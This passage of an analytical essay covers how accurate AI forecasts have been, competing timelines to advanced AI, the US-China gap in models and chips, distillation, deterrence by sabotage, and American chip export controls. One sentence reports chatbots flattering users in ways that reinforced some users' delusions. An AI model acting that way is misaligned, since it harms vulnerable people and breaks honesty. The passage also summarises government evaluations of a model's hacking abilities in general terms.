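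The superforecasters clearly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Multiplying their probabilities for the four results gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts. Neither figure should be taken literally, because multiplying assumes the results were independent, and the same improvements raised all the scores.

### Forecasts that came too early

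Many famous predictions have been wrong in the other direction. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 12 prominent forecasts it follows. Only the forecast of an olympiad gold medal had come true on time. One of the four misses was Hinton's forecast about radiologists. In the other three, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

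This one-in-five record is compatible with Todd's verdict on company leaders, though it sounds much worse. In the ledger, a forecast that comes true a month late is a miss, just like one that never comes true. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, though later than forecast, whereas radiologists still have jobs five years after Hinton's deadline. The ledger is also a selection of the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. The difference between late and wrong matters to policymakers, because a forecast that comes true a year late still leaves little time to prepare.

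### Two scenarios and their revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo probably has the best reputation of anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon, mainly because of his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but critics also admire the 2021 scenario's account of the technology. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published it.

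Some social forecasts went wrong, including the prediction that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into rival political territories. Selection is also a problem. If dozens of people had written scenarios in 2021, one would probably look impressive today by luck, and we would remember that one.

*AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Its authors presented this as the most likely scenario, but their median dates were later. They have since moved those dates both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers was late 2029. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved it to mid-2028 within about three months.

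In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a more demanding milestone would arrive before 2029. An AI meets this milestone if it is so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November Lifland and colleagues all expected the milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. The revision relied on METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence for that estimate.

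Good forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives. But if the median forecast can move by more than a year in three months, nobody should plan around a particular year.

The scenario can also be compared with the actual pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, which would put that step between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

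The estimate depends on how one averages. In the February assessment, giving each prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI companies' revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point. The method also assumes that if the scenario is right about the early stages, it will be right about the later ones. The early stages are mostly better products and bigger data centres, while the later ones depend on how AI research proceeds without people, which nobody has seen.

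### What the current dates refer to

Prominent forecasters now give dates from 2027 to the next century, but they are forecasting different things. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

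Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses that term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. Most people couldn't have discovered general relativity, so Legg's earlier date may reflect an easier standard more than greater optimism.

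Surveys of researchers give much later dates. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), who questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. Grace's team asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Estimate |
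|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best people without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Legg, November 2026 | An agent can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI could take over the world and at least double the pace of science | Median 2038 |
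| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

The survey's two dates are hard to reconcile. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could surely do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. The date for tasks had also moved 13 years earlier since a similar survey the year before, so researchers evidently don't have stable opinions. The 2024 survey's error of about 28 years on mathematics suggests that their dates may also be far too late. Knowing how to build AI doesn't seem to make people good at predicting when it will reach a given level.

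Ord's range may be more useful than his median. He is 80% confident that transformative AI will arrive between about three years and more than a century from now. That range rules out very little, but it could still give a government reason to prepare for an early arrival without abandoning projects that take ten years.

### Why good forecasts of AI may not be good forecasts of society

Benchmark scores are based on fixed questions and have mostly followed trends. Social change is harder to forecast because it has no fixed set of questions or agreed score, and because it depends on people who may read the forecast and act on it. If a warning persuades a government to prevent a disaster, the warning will look wrong afterwards. Lifland and colleagues want people to slow down deliberately, but their dates assume that nobody does.

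The record so far suggests that forecasting short-term events and forecasting long-term risks are separate skills. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who did best on short-term questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy is so far of little help in deciding whose estimates of those risks to believe. In August the AI Futures Project said its scenario's biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI. It also saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

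Other forecasters have had similar trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections on a large scale, and that this had not happened by September 2025. Few people foresaw how many would turn to AI for companionship, or that chatbots' flattery would reinforce some users' delusions.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now. But they were predicting that things would stay roughly the same, and such predictions are usually right. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

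The participants who underestimated AI's test scores also overestimated how fast people would build climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was about 10,000. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and it cost $7.50. Two technologies are a small sample, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that building and deploying things takes longer than inventing them.

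This limits how far success on benchmarks can support the claim that these years are critical, because the claim requires permanence and leverage as well as speed. Suppose someone thinks that, if AI advances quickly, there is a 30% chance both that its results will last and that early action will have an unusually large effect on them. Even if better benchmark scores convinced them that AI will advance quickly, their probability of a critical period would be only 30%.

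### Who gains from an early date or a late one

Companies that expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in saying so, because an early date attracts investors and recruits and makes their views matter more to governments. Yet their leaders' forecasts have recently been more accurate than those of people with less at stake, perhaps because they see new models first. Williams points out that some people who don't work for these companies also expect AGI soon, including AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records, so commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's belief.

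Some people outside the companies have ideological reasons to prefer an early date. Lifland and his colleagues want AI research to pause as soon as possible, and a pause would be harder to justify if superintelligence were thirty years away. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which urges people to work on risks from AI. MacAskill warned in his paper that people like himself, who want the world to do more about the risk of extinction, might unconsciously exaggerate that risk.

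Some people and companies also benefit from forecasts that put the turning point far off. Nvidia can make a better case for selling chips to China if no decisive moment is near. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book on the same theme for 2027, so they would have a lot to lose by changing their minds.

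Bayes' rule gives a sensible way to discount a forecast from someone with a stake in it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company's chief executive would predict AGI within three years if it were near, and a 75% chance if it weren't. The prediction is then only 1.2 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, so it should raise a 34% probability that AGI is near to just 38%. The prediction deserves some weight, but much less than the speaker's knowledge might suggest.

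A forecast deserves more trust when it goes against the forecaster's interests. By the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later, although its best-known work had 2027 in the title and an early date made its case for a pause stronger. That revision makes it harder to dismiss the earlier dates it gave in 2026 as campaigning. MacAskill had published the standard argument that we do not live at a decisive time before he decided that AI might be an exception, and he had nothing obvious to gain by undermining his own paper.

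## Whether a lead gained now would last

People who agreed that powerful AI would arrive in 2028 could still disagree about how long the first country to build it would stay ahead. Most independent estimates from 2026 put Chinese models about four to eight months behind American ones. Choices that widen or narrow that gap now could shape the balance of power for decades if the gap tends to grow. A lead would still be worth having if followers always catch up within a year, but it would not last long.

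### How a lead could grow

Anthropic expects a lead in chips to grow for two reasons. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms that get more out of each chip, and better models speed up the next round of research. Revenue adds to both effects, because a leader with more customers can buy more chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

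But a lead grows only if the leader improves *faster* than its rival. If both countries' models double in capability every six months, a six-month lead stays at six months forever. Suppose instead that the follower progresses at a fraction *f* of the leader's pace, and let the lead be the time the follower would need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's present level. Then:

*lead after t months = starting lead + t × (1 − f) ÷ f*

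| Follower's pace, compared with the leader's | A six-month lead after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 120% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 9 months | 12 months |
| 57% | 15 months | 24 months |

Anthropic's hopeful scenario has American models 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. For the lead to grow that much from six months, Chinese labs would have to progress at only 57% to 80% of the American pace for about two years. A worsening chip shortage could plausibly slow them that much. It is harder to say how much AI-assisted research would add to the lead. A one-off speed-up in American research would widen it once, while a self-sustaining loop would keep widening it. In Lambert's (2026) interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Denain, of Epoch AI, didn't think the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published by September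 were strong evidence that such a loop was imminent.

### What six months is worth

A lead of a given length puts the leader further ahead when AI is improving faster. With a six-month lead, the leader's capability is 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, times its rival's if capability doubles every seven months, and 2^(6/3.5), or about 3.3, times if it doubles every three and a half months. In METR's time horizons, if the leader's model completes half of 16-hour tasks, its rival's completes half of 9-hour tasks on the slower trend and half of 5-hour tasks on the faster one. With a 24-month lead, the leader's capability would be about 11 times its rival's on the slower trend and more than 100 times on the faster one.

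The gap between two countries' AI models can shrink when measured in months while growing when measured in capability. Suppose a country was seven months behind the leader when capability doubled every seven months, so its models were half as capable as the leader's. If it is now five months behind and capability doubles every three and a half months, its models are only about 37% as capable. Headlines about China closing the gap could therefore be accurate even if Chinese models were falling further behind in capability.

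Faster progress widens the capability gap between the leader and a rival six months behind, but it doesn't give the leader more time. The rival will still have a model as good as today's best in six months. If the leader wants to use the lead for safety work, its researchers get the same six months and have to study models that are changing faster. The wider gap mainly helps someone who can turn it into an advantage before the rival catches up, as an intelligence agency might by breaking into computer networks.

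### How followers catch up

American companies have had far more compute than Chinese ones for years. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. When training compute grows fourfold a year, that roughly sevenfold advantage equals about 17 months of growth. Chinese models trail by less than half that, so Chinese labs must have been making up much of the difference in other ways.

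Followers can catch up by using ideas that somebody else has already tested. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that models could learn to reason at length, though it didn't publish the method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same, and described how it had trained the model. Researchers also take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. These moves erode a company's lead more than a country's, unless the researchers emigrate. If a thief copied a model's parameters, the leader would immediately lose the advantage that model gave it, but it would still have more chips for building the next one.

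Competitors don't have to steal open-weight models, because anyone can download them. Since January 2026, the best of these models have been only four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI, so even a new laboratory can start close to the frontier. Following the leaders is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier laboratories and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so China's position doesn't depend on any one laboratory's success.

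American companies worry most about distillation, in which a lab trains its model to copy a stronger model's answers or uses the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and an ex-ByteDance researcher said distillation saves them from investing in their own data pipelines. Anthropic also says Chinese labs use American models as research tools. If so, they share in one of the American labs' main advantages, since their researchers can rent nearly the same assistant. American companies could prevent this by keeping their best models to themselves, but they would lose revenue.

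A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The size of this effect is less certain than the report suggests. The independent analyst scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Chinese labs' scores on one popular index had risen faster than American labs' since about August to October 2025. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, could explain this, but so could the relative ease of repeating what others have already done, or training aimed at well-known tests. The analyst also looked at the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, which may simply have been lucky.

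American efforts to stop distillation are starting to provide better evidence. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but hadn't done so by the 26th, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Those safeguards would not have delayed a company that didn't depend on distillation.

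Distillation has limits even when nobody blocks it. It requires compute, and a follower can copy only what the leader lets customers use. Distillation can keep a follower close behind, but the follower would need its own discoveries to take the lead.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The analyst scaling01 measured the gap between American and Chinese models in two ways. The first estimate looked back from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, and found that American models had reached its level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The second projected how long Chinese models would take to match Claude Mythos Preview after its release, giving 8.6 months on Moonshot's own trend and 11 months on China's national trend. The projected gap is longer because Mythos Preview was a large jump and Chinese models have been improving more slowly on the index used. It is also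 less certain because it assumes that past trends continue.

CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, but the company had chosen which tests to report. CAISI settled on its tests in advance and included some that weren't public. On a private software engineering test, DeepSeek's model scored 44%, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the gap at three to 12 months.

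| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, 4 at the least and 14 at the most |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| scaling01, looking backward | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, looking forward | Time to match Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 months |

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. But scores bunch together near the top when a test is easy for the models being compared. DeepSeek's model got 90% on a set of hard science questions and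 GPT-5.5 got 96%, yet on CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task are about 13 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's assumed lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later, British and American government testers published an evaluation of the model's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never used one to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.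 It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended network.

America's lead was therefore much larger in hacking than in everyday coding, where Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. America's lead may be larger than any public comparison shows, because American companies have kept their most capable models private. CAISI and scaling01 also made their estimates before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

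### How large the chip gap is

Anthropic's *2028* paper cites a projection that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI similarly estimates that the figure will be below 4% in 2026 and could be around 1% by 2028 if China can't get foreign memory chips. It also estimates that a large Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

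These figures compare Huawei with Nvidia. The gap between the countries is much smaller because Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips, which they buy legally, rent abroad or get from smugglers. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if it tightened its restrictions. At fourfold growth a year, going from a sevenfold to an elevenfold advantage would add about four months to the lead. That would not be enough to turn today's gap into a 12-to-24-month lead, so Anthropic's scenario also depends on stopping distillation or on the advantage in chips continuing to grow.

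Chip totals can also mislead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that to keep up, China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory. It estimates that China could match a training run on 100,000 chips, and perhaps one on 300,000 to 500,000. By 2030, though, a frontier model might need millions, and a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips would no longer be enough. If that is right, the chip gap could matter much more in the next few years than it has so far, and the small gap between models today is weak evidence of how large the gap will be in 2029.

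The best evidence against a lasting chip advantage would be a frontier model trained on Chinese chips. A few Chinese models, not necessarily at the frontier, have been trained on such chips. WireScreen, a company that sells supply-chain data, counts two of the 22 notable models built in China by 2025 in its *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, visited Huawei in March 2026 and found it behind the frontier but impressively self-sufficient. He says in the council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that Huawei makes the chips, designs the model, runs the cloud service and applies them all to particular industries.

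Chinese companies can therefore do without American chips, though with some loss of capability. Z.AI claims to have reduced that loss with a new design that lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. CSIS also notes that in 2022 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced more advanced chips than experts had thought possible with its machines. Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chips will catch up, and the projections support this view, but similar projections have missed unexpected advances before.

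### No finish line

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks neither the United States nor China can achieve lasting dominance. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the two countries compete over the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, global adoption of their technology and standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. An advantage in one of these areas doesn't automatically bring an advantage in another. Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in advanced services and Chinese firms ahead in cheap models and machines.

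This describes 2026 fairly well. America has most of the compute and the best models, while China leads in robots. But Kahl's conclusion depends on these areas staying separate. If a frontier model could design better robots, run factories and find new ways to make chips, a lead in models would lead to an advantage in the other areas too, as Anthropic expects when it ranks intelligence above the other fronts. So far models have helped much more with software than with factories, so Kahl's argument is strong for the next few years, but it is weaker for a world with superintelligence.

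Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom the Lowy Institute quotes, accepts that AI is important but doubts that anyone will gain a decisive advantage by being first to superintelligence. He prefers to talk about winning "the AI future" rather than the AI race. For the United States, that would mean building power plants, reviving manufacturing and getting companies to use AI. He warns that China might do better once compute stops being the main bottleneck.

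### Ding's case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding has the most developed theory of why the frontier may matter less than adoption. In a 2024 book, he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology across many industries, which takes decades and large numbers of ordinary engineers. The usual account of how technology changes the balance of power is that a country rises by dominating an important new industry.

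Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economic power, in part because it trained far more people to use new machine tools in all sorts of factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. The United States stayed ahead because it spread computing more widely through its economy.

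On this theory, a lead in adoption can last for generations, while a six-month lead in models hardly matters. The most useful government policies are then slow ones, such as training engineers and helping ordinary firms use AI, and few of them depend on acting before 2030. Mallaby also thinks adoption will decide the contest. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects institutions to slow adoption, and he adds that a country needs data centres and electricity to use a model widely.

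Mallaby and Ding disagree about who is ahead. Mallaby was struck by how much Chinese firms concentrate on practical uses, such as cameras and robots that inspect and repair high-speed trains. Ding thinks China is bad at spreading new technology. Lower prices could give China an advantage abroad, even in America. According to Huxiu's summary, Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American ones. The House committee found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026), Lauryn Williams suggests that America's strategy of relying on frontier models may be losing ground to them.

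Ding's cases involve economic power, so a government could be right to follow his advice about the economy and still worry about being a year behind in hacking, which doesn't depend on wide adoption.

### Whether a rival would sit still

A country that can't catch up might try to hold the leader back. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argued that this threat could keep the peace. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it, go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally attack power stations or the data centres themselves.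 Governments would expect this response, so none would make the attempt.

If deterrence works for AI, a lead can grow only until it frightens the other side. Katzke and Futerman give a similar warning in their case against racing. But nuclear deterrence is an imperfect model because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A government might mistake an ordinary product for such a bid and start a war.

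The rival also has to know what the leader is doing. Satellites can detect a new data centre under construction, but not a model improving its successors inside an old one. CSIS expects China to hide its progress and thinks the United States might discover major advances one or two years late. Sabotage might not achieve much, since a company can keep copies of a model in several places and resume work elsewhere. A country well behind in AI would probably also be worse at AI-assisted hacking, though it would still have human spies and missiles.

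Mallaby hopes that parity will keep the peace. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs did so while nobody else had them, and suggests that a somewhat stronger China might make AI more stable too. Because this is a single case from the end of a world war, it supports his hope only a little.

Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China would look for leverage beyond AI laboratories, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. America's lead in compute depends on chips from Taiwan, so a blockade could damage that lead more than any hacker could. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors, so Beijing would have to want to stop America very badly to impose a blockade.

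### What would show which side is gaining

The clearest test is how long Chinese labs take to match each big American advance. Scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027. If that happens, taking 15 months to match the next advance of similar size would mean the American lead is growing, while taking six would mean it is shrinking. Testers would need private tests, like those CAISI uses, and access to the models that American companies are holding back.

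The events of November 2026 may show how much Chinese labs depend on American technology. GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when a new American rule restricted Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres on 19 November, so the rule can't explain the whole delay. Z.AI's source says the rule could now push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign compute entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, a one-year interval would halve Moonshot's pace. It would then take two years to match each year of progress by a leader that kept up the old pace, adding 12 months to its lag each time. But a laboratory that waits longer may release a better model, so capability matters more than release dates.

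If Chinese labs instead kept to their schedules without American chips or American models' answers to copy, that would be strong evidence that a lead in compute doesn't last. A frontier model trained entirely on Huawei's chips would be even stronger evidence. Ding's theory will take longer to test. It would gain a lot of support if one country had the best models for ten years while the other's productivity grew faster because more of its firms used AI.

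## How the disagreement shapes positions on chip exports to China

American chip controls are older than the public argument about superintelligence, and the officials who designed them were planning for the decade ahead. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, explained their thinking in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) on 16 September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT came out. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. His reason was that a few technologies, including computing, would matter far more than others over the coming decade.

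Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* calls these the broadest export controls in decades, intended to slow China's progress dramatically or even freeze it. Critics objected at once that the controls would help Chinese chipmakers, which is still the main objection four years later. They argued, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, that Chinese designers couldn't win customers while Nvidia's chips were better, and couldn't improve their own chips without customers. If Washington removed Nvidia from the market, the Chinese designers would get those customers.

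### How beliefs about timing entered the policy

Superintelligence became part of the argument about chip exports after ChatGPT. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) traces even the 2022 controls to a belief in scaling. It cites Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. By 2023 superintelligence seemed only a few years away, and Brookings thinks this is why the Biden administration tightened the controls that October and wrote the diffusion rule of January 2025.

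Sullivan's own account is more cautious. He had planned for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive early, but he hadn't predicted that it would. In the summer of 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he told the host, Nathan Labenz, that it was a distinct possibility within a couple of years, but that he wasn't certain of it even by 2030.

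The diffusion rule, which was never enforced, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and covered the parameters of some AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The repeal suited an administration that wanted other countries to adopt American technology. As Sullivan and Feldman observe, people with that priority often assume that rivals can copy breakthroughs anyway.

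Trump's December 2025 decision on the H200 rested on a judgement about Huawei's chips, and he announced no forecast about AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. The bureau, which writes these rules for the Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but now promised to consider each application individually. Under the rule, a company may ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The sales mustn't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and the buyer has to stop banned parties from using the chips remotely. The government also collects 25% of the price.

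These terms suit a government that wants to stay ahead but also sees chips as a normal market, but they make little sense for someone who thinks superintelligence is near and that building it depends on American chips. By late February no H200 chips had reached China under the new policy, because both governments were still reviewing the sales.

The next big change tightened the controls. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best American chips, but they could legally rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for any data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media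 use for recommendations. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies operating in those countries are mostly exempt.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" throughout as the official term for artificial intelligence, not as a forecast. According to a footnote, an executive order substituted the phrase in official language. The stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train and run models that could help with weapons, spying and cyberattacks. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead in the AI race, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule's immediate cause was a scandal over chips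 that had reached Chinese users through Southeast Asia. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce issued it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Congress may go further. On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some of the company's chips into China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the restrictions on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200. The MATCH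 Act would ban the export to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than its best but essential to Chinese chipmaking.

The two bills suit different timelines. An 18-month restriction passed this December would last until mid-2028. The forecasters with the shortest timelines expect AI to have already taken over AI research by then. The ban on machines would matter most in the 2030s.

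### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to state such assumptions openly. Their January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs asks whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long while, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate and sell cheaply. Two answers to each question give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds, each with its own policy:

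| | Copying is hard | Copying is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, China racing | Tighten controls as far as anyone can enforce them, consider a crash programme, seek mutual restraint | Harden defences; chip controls may buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
| Superintelligence, China not racing | Guard models, compute and key staff; slow down for safety | Use a brief lead to build defences and safeguards |
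| AI levels off, China racing | Keep controls to slow China, without hindering sales elsewhere | Spread American systems quickly; controls help less and may even backfire |
| AI levels off, China not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Brookings bases its argument on Sullivan and Feldman's advice for the top left-hand world. But Sullivan and Feldman would also keep chip controls in a world where AI levels off, provided that China is racing and copying is hard. They think the controls would be nearly useless in a world with superintelligence if China had plenty of its own chips. Chip policy therefore depends on how easily a rival can catch up as well as on how soon powerful AI arrives.

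They advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. A government should also ask which decisions it could reverse. The United States can't fully reverse a decision to sell chips to China or to withhold them. It can't recall an H200 once it is in China, and it may not win back a customer who has switched to Huawei. Exported chips go out of date in a few years, whereas a rival chip industry can keep growing. But if superintelligence arrived while the chips were still useful, there would be no time to correct the mistake of selling them.

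Policy can also change which of the framework's worlds a country is in. Tighter export controls make copying harder, as intended, but they might also persuade Beijing to race. The framework doesn't assign probabilities to these effects, so two officials could both apply it correctly and still disagree about exporting the H200.

### The case for withholding chips

Sullivan (2026) wants strict controls on chip exports whether or not a decisive moment is near. In *The Tech High Ground*, he writes that the contest with China "has no end date" and that picturing it as a race to a finish line is misleading. He still thinks that relaxing the controls would give up one of the greatest advantages America and its allies have, because computing power speeds up AI, and AI speeds up science and military technology. He recommends a "small yard, high fence", which means tight controls on a few technologies.

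Labenz told Sullivan that the "small yard" of restricted technology has been growing. Supporters of the controls first wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, then to prevent China from building frontier models, and later to ensure that America could at least run ten times as many AI workers. A person in China could reasonably wonder whether Washington was trying to deny them an AI doctor. Sullivan said it wasn't, and that the aim was still a security advantage. He argued that nobody could sell chips to China for hospitals alone, because its technology companies have close ties to its army. His argument explains why the controls are broad, but also suggests the yard is hard to keep small when almost any advanced chip could serve a military purpose.

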